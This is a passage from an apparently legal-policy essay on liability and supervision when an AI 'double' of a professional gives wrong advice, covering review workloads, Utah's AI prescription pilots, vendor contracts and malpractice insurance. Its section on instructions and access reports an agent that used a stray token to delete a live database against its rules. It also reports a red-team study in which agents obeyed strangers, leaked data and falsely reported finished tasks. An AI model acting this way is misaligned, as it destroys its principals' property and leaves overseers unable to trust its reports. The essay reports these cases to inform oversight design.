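Even then, the likeness would matter only if it settled something in dispute. The hypothetical lawyer practises alone, chose the software and put it on their own website, so the worker can connect the lawyer to the answer without mentioning the voice. The likeness could matter more in a claim against a professor whose university runs the agent modelled on them, because the professor's name may be the main thing connecting them to the advice. But that professor may also have had little control over what the agent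 told people, which is a good reason for a court to hesitate.

The half-price letter would probably bind the lawyer even if the Assistant had sent it, because the visitor didn't need to recognise anyone's voice to believe the offer was real.

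## Whether a professional can really supervise the agent

A professor can fairly say that someone else was in charge if the university runs the double, but the hypothetical employment lawyer can't, because the lawyer wrote the double's instructions and can switch it off. Most arguments for holding the lawyer responsible assume that these powers give the lawyer control. But a lawyer who is asleep, or who has 99 other conversations to read, may have that control only in theory.

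### How long it takes to read everything

Lenny Rachitsky's double has about 100 conversations a day. If he spent five minutes checking each one, he would need 8 hours 20 minutes a day, seven days a week. People build doubles to save time, so full review at that volume removes the reason for having one. Skimming each conversation for 30 seconds would take only 50 minutes a day, but a skim is more likely to catch a rude reply than a wrong deadline, because the wording doesn't show that the date is wrong.

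Many practices are much smaller. If the invented lawyer's double answers 2,000 enquiries a year, or five or six a day, the lawyer could read each day's conversations in under half an hour. This would still save time if the lawyer would otherwise have spent 20 minutes on each one in person. A lawyer with so few enquiries can't claim that checking them was impossible.

The owner of a busy double could have software pick out the risky conversations. If it flagged ten of the day's 100, the owner could read those in 50 minutes. But the software has to flag the right ten, and a keyword search for "deadline" would miss a worker who types "how long have I got?" A language model would probably recognize the question as one about a deadline, but Kolt's warning about using AI to monitor AI applies here too.

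### California's argument over what to check

California's lawyers have been arguing about a similar problem since the State Bar proposed adding AI to the comments on its conduct rules. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, objects to wording that would require lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output they use for a client. He works for Steno, which sells technology to lawyers and so has a commercial interest in looser rules.

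Suppose a lawyer asks an AI agent to answer an opponent's brief. The agent may run dozens of searches, discard some arguments and rewrite others before the lawyer sees a draft. Stephens argues that a lawyer who checks only the finished document can miss a mistake made along the way, but that retracing every step means redoing the work by hand.

A double that takes on new clients could cause the same trouble. Suppose it talks to a dismissed worker for an hour and sends the lawyer a summary, leaving out that the worker had complained about unsafe machinery. That complaint might support a separate claim with a much shorter deadline. The lawyer could check every sentence of the summary and find nothing wrong.

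Stephens describes one possible outcome, an exception under which thoroughly checking the final output would be enough. That would make agents practical to use, but it wouldn't help the worker with the unsafe machinery. Stephens also warns that lawyers may ignore rules they find unworkable.

The committee that drafted the proposals chose not to write a separate rule for AI, although the state's Supreme Court had asked it to consider agents. In its view, AI changes how lawyers work without changing who is responsible, so the existing duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision should cover it. This approach is practical because those duties will outlast any particular product, and the bar can put the details about agents in its practical guidance, which is easier to update than a rule.

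The drafters also changed the wording after the first round of comments. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, quotes the June version, which would have lawyers exercise professional judgment over "all aspects" of their use of technology. Stephens appears to be criticising the earlier draft. The new wording partly addresses his criticism, because professional judgment can include deciding that a step doesn't need checking. But it could also mean that lawyers must account for computations they cannot inspect.

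Morris, a partner at the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani commenting in a personal capacity, supports the committee's general approach but would limit the duty to "material" aspects and let the amount of review depend on the risk. A lawyer would consider how important the task is, how independently the software works, whether anyone outside the firm will rely on the result, and how bad a mistake would be. Formatting a document would need little checking, and advice to a client would need much more.

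Morris also suggests that firms set up controls for agents in advance. These include limits on what an agent may do and which records it can reach, and a requirement that a lawyer approve important outside messages, court filings, advice and anything irreversible.

Reviewing work in proportion to its risk is more sensible than checking everything or checking only at the end, but the person who judges the risk saves time by judging it to be low. The lawyer in the example might have thought that enquiries at night were harmless because the visitors weren't clients yet. Morris's approval points leave less to the lawyer's judgment. Telling a dismissed worker how long they have to sue is plainly advice, so his proposal, like the bar's guidance, would have stopped the double's answer about the deadline. The dispute matters much more for agents that help a lawyer draft than for doubles that advise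 strangers.

### Utah's prescriptions

Utah has let companies begin with full human review and reduce it as the evidence builds. Its medical pilots let AI take over decisions that a licensed professional would normally make, but they aren't doubles because they don't imitate particular doctors.

#### Nolla Health's acne treatments

Nolla Health's app photographs a patient's face, asks about their medical history and can prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reported the company's plan in October. Under it, doctors stay involved in each of the first 100 prescriptions. The AI then issues prescriptions up to the 500th by itself, and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors review only a sample.

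The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a stricter account. In the first stage, two Utah-licensed physicians must independently approve every prescription. Before moving to weekly reviews after the fact, the company must show at least 95 per cent agreement between the physicians and the AI across hundreds of cases, and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy. In the final stage, physicians audit at least 10 per cent of cases each month, along with every case in which someone reports harm. A severe injury would return the whole service to full review.

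These stages are easier to defend because the AI can do so little. It can't prescribe pills, and it must refer severe cases to a human. A lawyer could limit a double similarly, for example by letting it explain how a first meeting works but not how long anyone has to sue.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Nolla's terms for patients can't exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. Patients who suffer physical harm can still use any legal remedy that the agreement hasn't expressly waived or modified, though they aren't guaranteed to win.

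#### Doctronic's renewals

An earlier pilot lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review renewals after they reach a pharmacy, and then they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

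The state later tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. The owner of a double should likewise test and release it one subject at a time, because a hundred good answers about what to bring to a meeting are no evidence that it will give the right deadline for a whistleblowing claim.

Patients in the renewal pilot keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic. The doctors get more protection, because Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI, is merely the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. That agreement is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of AI Policy's public statements that licensed professionals carry responsibility for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched".

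The protection is reasonable because a doctor who never saw a renewal had no chance to correct it, and disciplining them would make them a moral crumple zone. But patients may take the name on the prescription to mean that a doctor considered their case. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

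The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state in April to object to the pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) supported the signatories and demanded physician oversight that was "substantive, not symbolic".

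In slides about the pilot's early results, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before deciding.

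### What a weekly sample can find

Suppose a double has 700 conversations a week and its owner, instead of reading them all, reads 35 chosen at random. At five minutes each, this takes just under three hours. Suppose too that the owner notices every mistake in those 35.

| Conversations that week with a serious mistake | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 7 (1 in 100) | 30% |
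| 70 (1 in 10) | 98% |

The owner will almost certainly discover a fault that affects one conversation in ten. If a fault affects one in 100, the chance of finding it rises to 94 per cent after eight weeks, but by then about 56 people will have had a bad answer. An owner who finds the fault can at least search the logs for the other people affected and warn them.

A sample with no serious mistakes doesn't rule out dozens of them in the rest of the week's conversations. If 56 of the 700 conversations contained one, the owner's sample would still include none of those 56 about one time in 20.

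Sampling gives very little protection to a worker who asks one question on one night. If the double's "one year" was a rare slip, there was a 95 per cent chance that nobody would review it. If the double gave everyone the same answer, the lawyer could have found the fault in a minute by asking it about the deadline. Testing obvious questions in advance is therefore much better than waiting for them to turn up in a sample.

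Utah's early stages do better because physicians review every case. If a fault affected one prescription in 100, a review of the first 500 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one faulty prescription. If it affected one in 1,000, the chance would be only 39 per cent, so a clean record over 500 cases is weak evidence that rare faults are absent.

Nolla's physicians also review every reported case of harm. This works fairly well for acne, because a patient with a burning rash knows something is wrong. But the worker felt fine about the deadline until the eighth month, when it was too late for a report to help.

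### How well people catch AI errors

A professional can read a conversation and still miss what is wrong with it. In an experiment published in 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made some suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82 to 45 per cent.

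These radiologists had time to look at every scan and did so, but the wrong suggestion still seems to have influenced what they thought they saw. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer *automation bias*.

Checking a legal deadline is easier than checking a mammogram, because a lawyer can look up the rule. But a lawyer who reads 100 confident, mostly correct answers may stop looking up the rules. If the owner in the sampling example noticed only half the mistakes they read, the chance of catching the single bad conversation would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent.

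The vendor could reduce the problem by showing the owner the client's question but hiding the double's answer until the owner had thought of their own. This would be too slow to do for every conversation, but reasonable for the few in which someone could lose a legal claim. Dratsch's results also suggest caution about giving the review to the most junior person in the office, who may have the most time but be the easiest to mislead.

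### Instructions and access

Checking an AI agent's answers comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its main database this way in April 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, recounts that a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.

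The deletion took about nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would have struggled to stop it. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. The token allowed the deletion, and the cloud provider's system did not require anyone to confirm it.

In September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa points out that PocketOS doesn't quite fit this description, because the agent disobeyed its written rules. But it stayed within the access that people had left available to it, which they could have removed beforehand.

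*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in a study with far more people testing the agents. The AI agents had email accounts, file storage and almost unlimited control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, 20 researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. The agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and, in some cases, reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

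The false reports matter most for supervision. If a lawyer asks a double each morning what it did overnight, the reply may be wrong in the very cases that need attention. The lawyer should check the sent-mail folder and the vendor's logs instead of relying on the double's summary.

Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents could carry out defined tasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it to their owner. An instruction such as "ask me if you are unsure" is therefore a poor safeguard. A rule that the professional must approve every engagement letter before it is sent is better, as long as the platform enforces it and the agent has no other way to send email.

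The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often a client would encounter them. The researchers were trying to break the agents and had put no restrictions on their tools, whereas a platform like Delphi's offers a short list of actions. The agents resisted some attacks and often asked for more instructions when they could have carried on alone. They ran on models from early 2026, and newer ones may behave better. But even a well-behaved double will sometimes make mistakes, so the argument for restricting its access applies to newer models too.

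### Supervision that would justify holding the professional responsible

A professional has the most control over the double before anyone talks to it. The hypothetical lawyer could have written the full fee into the letter, made the double send every question about deadlines to a human, or never connected the email account. These precautions would have worked even while the lawyer slept. If the platform offered them and the lawyer didn't use them, it is fair to hold the lawyer responsible for the harm they would have prevented. If the platform didn't offer them, the vendor should share the blame.

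Requiring approval before a message goes out can also justify holding the approver responsible, if that person has the time and information to say no. A lawyer who approves 40 letters in two minutes has hardly read them. A lawyer who chose to work that way has no good excuse for missing a fee quoted at half price. A junior employee has a much better excuse if the firm demanded that pace.

Reading conversations afterwards lets the professional control only what happens next. It can't justify blaming them for a wrong answer that no reasonable test would have revealed, but it can justify blaming them for leaving that answer uncorrected, especially if they had only five or six enquiries a day to read.

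An owner who checks weekly samples can fairly be blamed for missing a common fault, or for finding one and doing nothing, but the samples are a poor basis for blaming the owner for a single bad answer they didn't include. Choosing to rely on samples was reasonable if the double explained how to prepare for a meeting, but a bad choice if it told people when their legal rights expired.

Putting a professional's name on the result gives that person no control over it. The doctor in Utah who is only the named prescriber can't prevent an error they never see. There may still be good reasons to make such a doctor pay, for example that the doctor earns money from the arrangement, but careless supervision isn't one of them unless the doctor had agreed to supervise.

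An owner with too many conversations to check can usually limit the double to 20 a day, keep it off dangerous subjects or pay a qualified colleague to help. Checking 20 conversations at five minutes each takes 1 hour 40 minutes. This checking is part of the cost of offering legal advice safely through a double, and a lawyer who finds it too expensive can't fairly ask clients to bear the risk so that the service stays cheap.

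## Who pays in practice: contracts, insurance and proof

A court can decide that the employment lawyer owes the worker $80,000, but the worker gets the money only if the lawyer has it or an insurer pays. The lawyer may then try to recover some of it from the companies that supplied the software, but their contracts usually limit this to a small amount.

### What the suppliers promise

A vendor that *warrants* a double's answers promises they will be accurate. One that *indemnifies* the professional promises to cover claims other people bring. Standard terms also tend to include a cap on how much one side can owe the other.

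The table compares the *Terms of Service* (2026) of Personal AI, which pitches "digital twins" to lawyers, with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that build on its models.

| Subject | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the output | No warranty | No warranty |
| Checking the output | Customer must review it before using or sharing it | Customer must judge where human review is appropriate |
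| What users must be told | That they are dealing with an AI | Not to rely on factual statements without checking them |
| Outsiders' claims the company will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Cap on what it owes the customer | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

If the lawyer pays the vendor $100 a month, the cap is $1,200. Under Personal AI's terms, the lawyer might not get even that, because a separate clause excuses the company from liability for any loss caused by a double's output. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the lawyer could recover more by proving that the vendor knew about a serious fault and didn't fix it.

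The contract makes lawyers solely responsible for reviewing a double's output. But the company's own marketing suggests letting the double answer clients' basic questions, and a lawyer who does that can't review the answers before clients see them.

The lawyer may not be able to rely on the vendor's advertising either. The contract replaces all earlier written and spoken promises and warns that output may contain "hallucinations". A vendor with a similar clause could advertise a double that never makes things up, then argue that the lawyer had agreed to disregard the advertisement. Courts sometimes set such clauses aside, but mainly when the seller lied.

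OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) put responsibility on the user in much the same way. Users of Dots, the company's personal agents, are responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf, and must supervise them according to the risks. If someone builds a customised version of ChatGPT from their own articles, then as between them and the company, they are solely responsible for output based on that material.

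### Limits on professional advice

Personal AI doesn't ban professional advice, but its use policy forbids customers from passing the software off as a human or letting it decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place.

Model developers can be stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Coachvox, the British vendor whose clients include coaches and an astrologer, builds its service on OpenAI's technology. A professional on that platform may therefore have to follow OpenAI's rules without ever having dealt with the company. The invented lawyer would find it hard to argue that writing the double's instructions was enough involvement in a conversation they left unread for months.

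A customer who breaks a developer's rules can face legal bills as well as a suspended account. If a customer breaks Anthropic's usage policy, they must defend the company against any resulting claim and pay the judgment, and the cap doesn't limit this obligation. The September 2025 version of that policy required a qualified professional to review legal advice before consumers received it. A lawyer who built an unsupervised double directly on Claude could therefore have to pay Anthropic's legal costs as well as the worker's $80,000.

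### Whom the terms bind

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The worker didn't agree to the lawyer's contract with the vendor, so its $1,200 cap doesn't limit what the worker can claim from the vendor. The worker still needs a legal basis for that claim, and one is hard to find when the loss is purely financial.

Personal AI tries to close this route by having the customer accept the clause about losses from output on behalf of every "authorized user", a term that can include the people who talk to the double. But a lawyer can't normally sign away a stranger's right to sue without the stranger's permission, so the clause is a weak defence against the worker.

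A better method for vendors is to get the client's own agreement. According to Coachvox's *Our policies and processes explained*, everyone must accept its usage terms before their first chat. A client who clicks "agree" may have accepted limits on their right to sue, though consumer law can override unfair ones. A supplier who only receives an order from the double has not agreed to any such terms.

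Ask Ashleigh's *Terms & Conditions* cover AI personalities, some of which the vendor bases on real people. Under the terms, those people are not liable for what the AI says or does, and the vendor disclaims liability as well. If a court enforced both clauses, a client with a good complaint would have nobody to bring it against.

A lawyer would have trouble relying on a clause like this. Under the ABA's model Rule 1.8(h), a lawyer can't limit malpractice liability to a client in advance unless a different lawyer advises the client on that agreement. The rule gives less protection to a worker who never became a client, and it doesn't protect a coach's customers at all. David Sammel, a tennis coach who offers an AI service, requires other coaches who use it to cover any claims their students bring against him over advice based on it. If a coach passed on bad advice about training load and a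 student was injured, the coach could have to pay for both the injury and Sammel's defence.

Operators can also accept responsibility. In its *Terms of Service*, the company behind one AI coaching product takes responsibility for the coach's design, deployment and oversight and does not attribute liability to Anthropic. The clause cites AB 316, a California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but goes further than the law requires by not blaming the supplier either. This helps a client who needs to know whom to sue, provided the company can pay.

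### The vendor in the middle

The vendor accepted the model developer's liability cap, but it faces claims from clients who never accepted its own. Suppose a vendor pays a developer $50,000 a year, and the model starts misreading dates. Ten clients each lose $80,000 and win claims against the vendor. The vendor owes $800,000 and can recover at most $50,000 from the developer. It may recover nothing if a court classes the losses as *consequential*, meaning they followed only indirectly from the fault, because Anthropic's terms exclude such losses.

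A vendor in this position will try to pass the risk to the professional. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts in which the customer accepts Anthropic's terms along with its warning to check facts independently. Each company in the chain can pass that warning to the next, and finally to the client, who consulted the double because they didn't know the answer.

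Large companies can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a start-up buying access to a model or a sole practitioner buying a double usually can't. A professional who builds directly on a model, without a vendor, takes the vendor's place. If they spend $15 a month on the model, the developer's liability to them is capped at $180.

### What the lawyer's insurance covers

Professional indemnity insurance, which American lawyers call malpractice insurance, pays claims over mistakes in professional work. The policyholder normally pays the first part of each claim, known as the *excess* or deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

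Many policies don't mention AI, which insurers call *silent* cover. Under a silent policy, the main issue is whether the claim arose from the lawyer's professional services. The worker's claim probably did, because telling someone how long they have to sue is legal work whatever tool produces the answer. The insurer might reply that the double was a software product separate from the lawyer's practice. It might also object that the lawyer left the double off the application form, since a misleading answer to an important question can let an insurer cancel a policy. A lawyer should therefore tell the insurer about a double before opening it to the public.

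Most malpractice policies are *claims-made*, which means that the policy in force when the claim arrives pays. Suppose the lawyer's policy doesn't mention AI when the double tells the worker "one year", and the lawyer renews in the sixth month on terms that exclude AI. The worker complains in the eighth month, so the exclusion applies. If the lawyer had read the conversation and reported the problem to the insurer before renewing, the old policy might have covered the claim.

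#### AI exclusions

In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. It is broad enough to exclude claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. Under such a clause, the lawyer could lose cover because an AI double gave the wrong deadline, even if the deadline came from an article the lawyer wrote in 2015.

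In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and some claims such as libel, so the exclusions matter more to a coach whose double defames a rival than to a lawyer whose double misstates a deadline.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. A human receptionist who misremembers a deadline may mislead a few callers before somebody notices, but a double can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks, and a faulty model can affect thousands of doubles at once. An absolute exclusion is still too broad, because it denies cover both to a lawyer who approves every answer and to one who reads none. An insurer could instead exclude only legal advice that no lawyer had reviewed, which would give lawyers a financial reason to supervise.

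#### Insurance for the AI itself

Some insurers sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering it through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses an AI system, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an outside audit.

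A buyer needs to check what the policy covers. Suppose a double answers 95 per cent of test questions correctly when the insurer assesses it, and still does so a year later, but gives the worker a wrong answer. If the policy covers only a decline in performance, the insurer would pay nothing towards the worker's $80,000 loss. Such a policy would be more useful if the vendor had switched to a worse model and accuracy had dropped to 85 per cent. A lawyer whose malpractice policy excludes AI would need cover for individual mistakes.

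### Oregon's compulsory cover

In Oregon, lawyers in private practice whose main office is in the state must buy malpractice cover from the bar's Professional Liability Fund. According to the fund's *Who Qualifies for PLF Coverage?*, each pays $3,500 in 2026, before any discount for new lawyers. The policy covers up to $300,000 per claim, with no deductible and a further $75,000 for defence costs. Lawyers who practise privately in Oregon from a main office elsewhere must have substantially equivalent insurance.

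This would cover one worker's $80,000. But $300,000 is also the most the fund would pay for all claims against a lawyer in a year. If the double gave four workers the same wrong deadline and each lost $80,000, the lawyer would owe $320,000, which is $20,000 more than the fund would pay. Under the Professional Liability Fund's *Coverage Plan*, defence costs beyond a separate allowance also count towards the $300,000, so a long defence would leave less for the workers. The plan also has exclusions, so compulsory cover doesn't guarantee payment for every kind of mistake.

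The Professional Liability Fund's *Who We Are* describes Oregon as the only state that both requires lawyers to have malpractice insurance and provides it through a mandatory bar programme. In most other states, a lawyer can practise without it.

Even in Oregon, only about half of the roughly 14,000 active licensees who live there buy the fund's cover. Most of the others are exempt because they work for companies or the government, or teach law. Exempt lawyers can't practise privately, even unpaid, except where the exemption allows it. A law professor who claimed the exemption and then let a double advise dismissed workers could be breaking a licensing rule without cover from the fund. No bar requires business coaches and consultants to insure their doubles.

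### What the worker can prove

To win against the lawyer, the worker mainly needs to show what the double said and when. A screenshot would be enough, but few people screenshot an answer they have no reason to doubt, so the vendor's log is usually the best evidence.

Coachvox keeps the text of each question and reply, with dates and times. The professional can see every chat and delete individual chats at any time, but clients can reread their own only if the professional has switched that option on. A lawyer who uses Coachvox therefore controls much of the evidence against them.

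In the United States, people who expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, and courts can penalise those who destroy them. But a lawyer who deletes old chats in the fifth month, before anyone has noticed the mistake, may have had no reason to expect a claim and so no duty to keep them.

The worker may be able to get the log without suing. Under Coachvox's *Privacy policy* (2026), the vendor and the professional jointly control the data from conversations, and people in the EU or UK can ask either of them for it. Residents of five US states, including California, can also request their personal information. The vendor may keep records it reasonably expects to need for a legal claim, so a worker who suspects a mistake should write to both the vendor and the lawyer immediately.

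A log can also change. On Delphi, as of July 2025, an owner could rewrite a reply after the double sent it. The platform emailed the new version to the user unless the owner unticked a box. If the lawyer had changed "one year" to "180 days" the next morning, the email would probably have saved the worker's claim. With the box unticked, the log might show a court the right deadline even though the worker had never seen it. The worker would then need the vendor to have kept the original reply and the time of the edit.

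#### Proving why the double was wrong

A transcript may leave out the search results and hidden instructions that the lawyer needs to show that the vendor was at fault, and that the vendor needs to show that the model developer was.

Records of what an agent did may be spread across several companies. AI Andrew, a double of the computer scientist Andrew Ng, sends conversation data to Google to generate replies, to Anthropic for summaries and other background work, and to ElevenLabs for speech. Three other companies host its database, run its application servers and deliver its email. A lawyer investigating a mistake by a similar double might have to approach all six.

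A court can order companies to hand over the data they have, but this only helps if someone kept the relevant data. Anthropic's terms allow it to disclose a customer's confidential information when a court requires it, normally after notifying the customer.

A professional who cancels the subscription after a serious mistake can destroy the evidence. When a contract with Personal AI ends, the customer has 30 days to export their content before the company deletes or returns it. The double can't leave the platform, so the lawyer would also be unable to ask it the same question again with the old article removed. It would be wiser to close the double to visitors, keep the account open and save everything.

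Other clients' conversations could show whether the mistake was rare or a recurring fault. The lawyer may owe those clients confidentiality, so a court might order names removed or limit who can read the logs. The vendor could avoid much of this problem by searching its platform for the same wrong answer and reporting only how often it appeared.

### Who ends up paying the $80,000

Suppose a court accepts the worker's negligence claim in full. The lawyer's policy has a $5,000 excess, and the vendor's contract has the $1,200 cap. The table assumes that the vendor pays the whole $1,200 and the lawyer keeps it. In the last column, the lawyer has only $20,000 of their own.

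| Who bears the loss | Policy covers the double | Policy excludes AI | Policy excludes AI and the lawyer can't pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $75,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lawyer | $3,800 | $78,800 | $20,000 |
| Vendor | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Worker | $0 | $0 | $58,800 |

If the lawyer is insured, the insurer pays the worker $75,000 and the lawyer pays the $5,000 deductible, then recovers up to $1,200. In Oregon, where there is no deductible, the fund would pay the full $80,000 if its plan covered the claim.

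The vendor's share is the least certain figure in the table. Suing the vendor for $1,200 would probably cost more than that, and an insurer that has paid most of a claim may take over the right to sue. The lawyer might therefore pay the full $5,000, or the full $80,000 without insurance. If the vendor's terms exclude all losses from output, the lawyer may have no claim against it.

Suing the vendor directly would be worth the worker's effort mainly if the lawyer had no money and the log contained evidence of a fault in the platform.

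American litigants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, often with a share of whatever they recover. If the worker's new lawyer takes a third, the worker keeps about $53,000 of the $80,000. A lawyer paid this way may turn down a case against someone with no insurance and few assets, so an AI exclusion can keep a good claim out of court.

The half-price letter is a simpler case, and the lawyer alone bears the loss. If the usual fee is $6,000, the lawyer does the work for $3,000 and loses the other $3,000. Malpractice insurance covers harm to clients, not a lawyer's own bad bargains, and both Personal AI and Anthropic exclude lost revenue from what they owe their customers.
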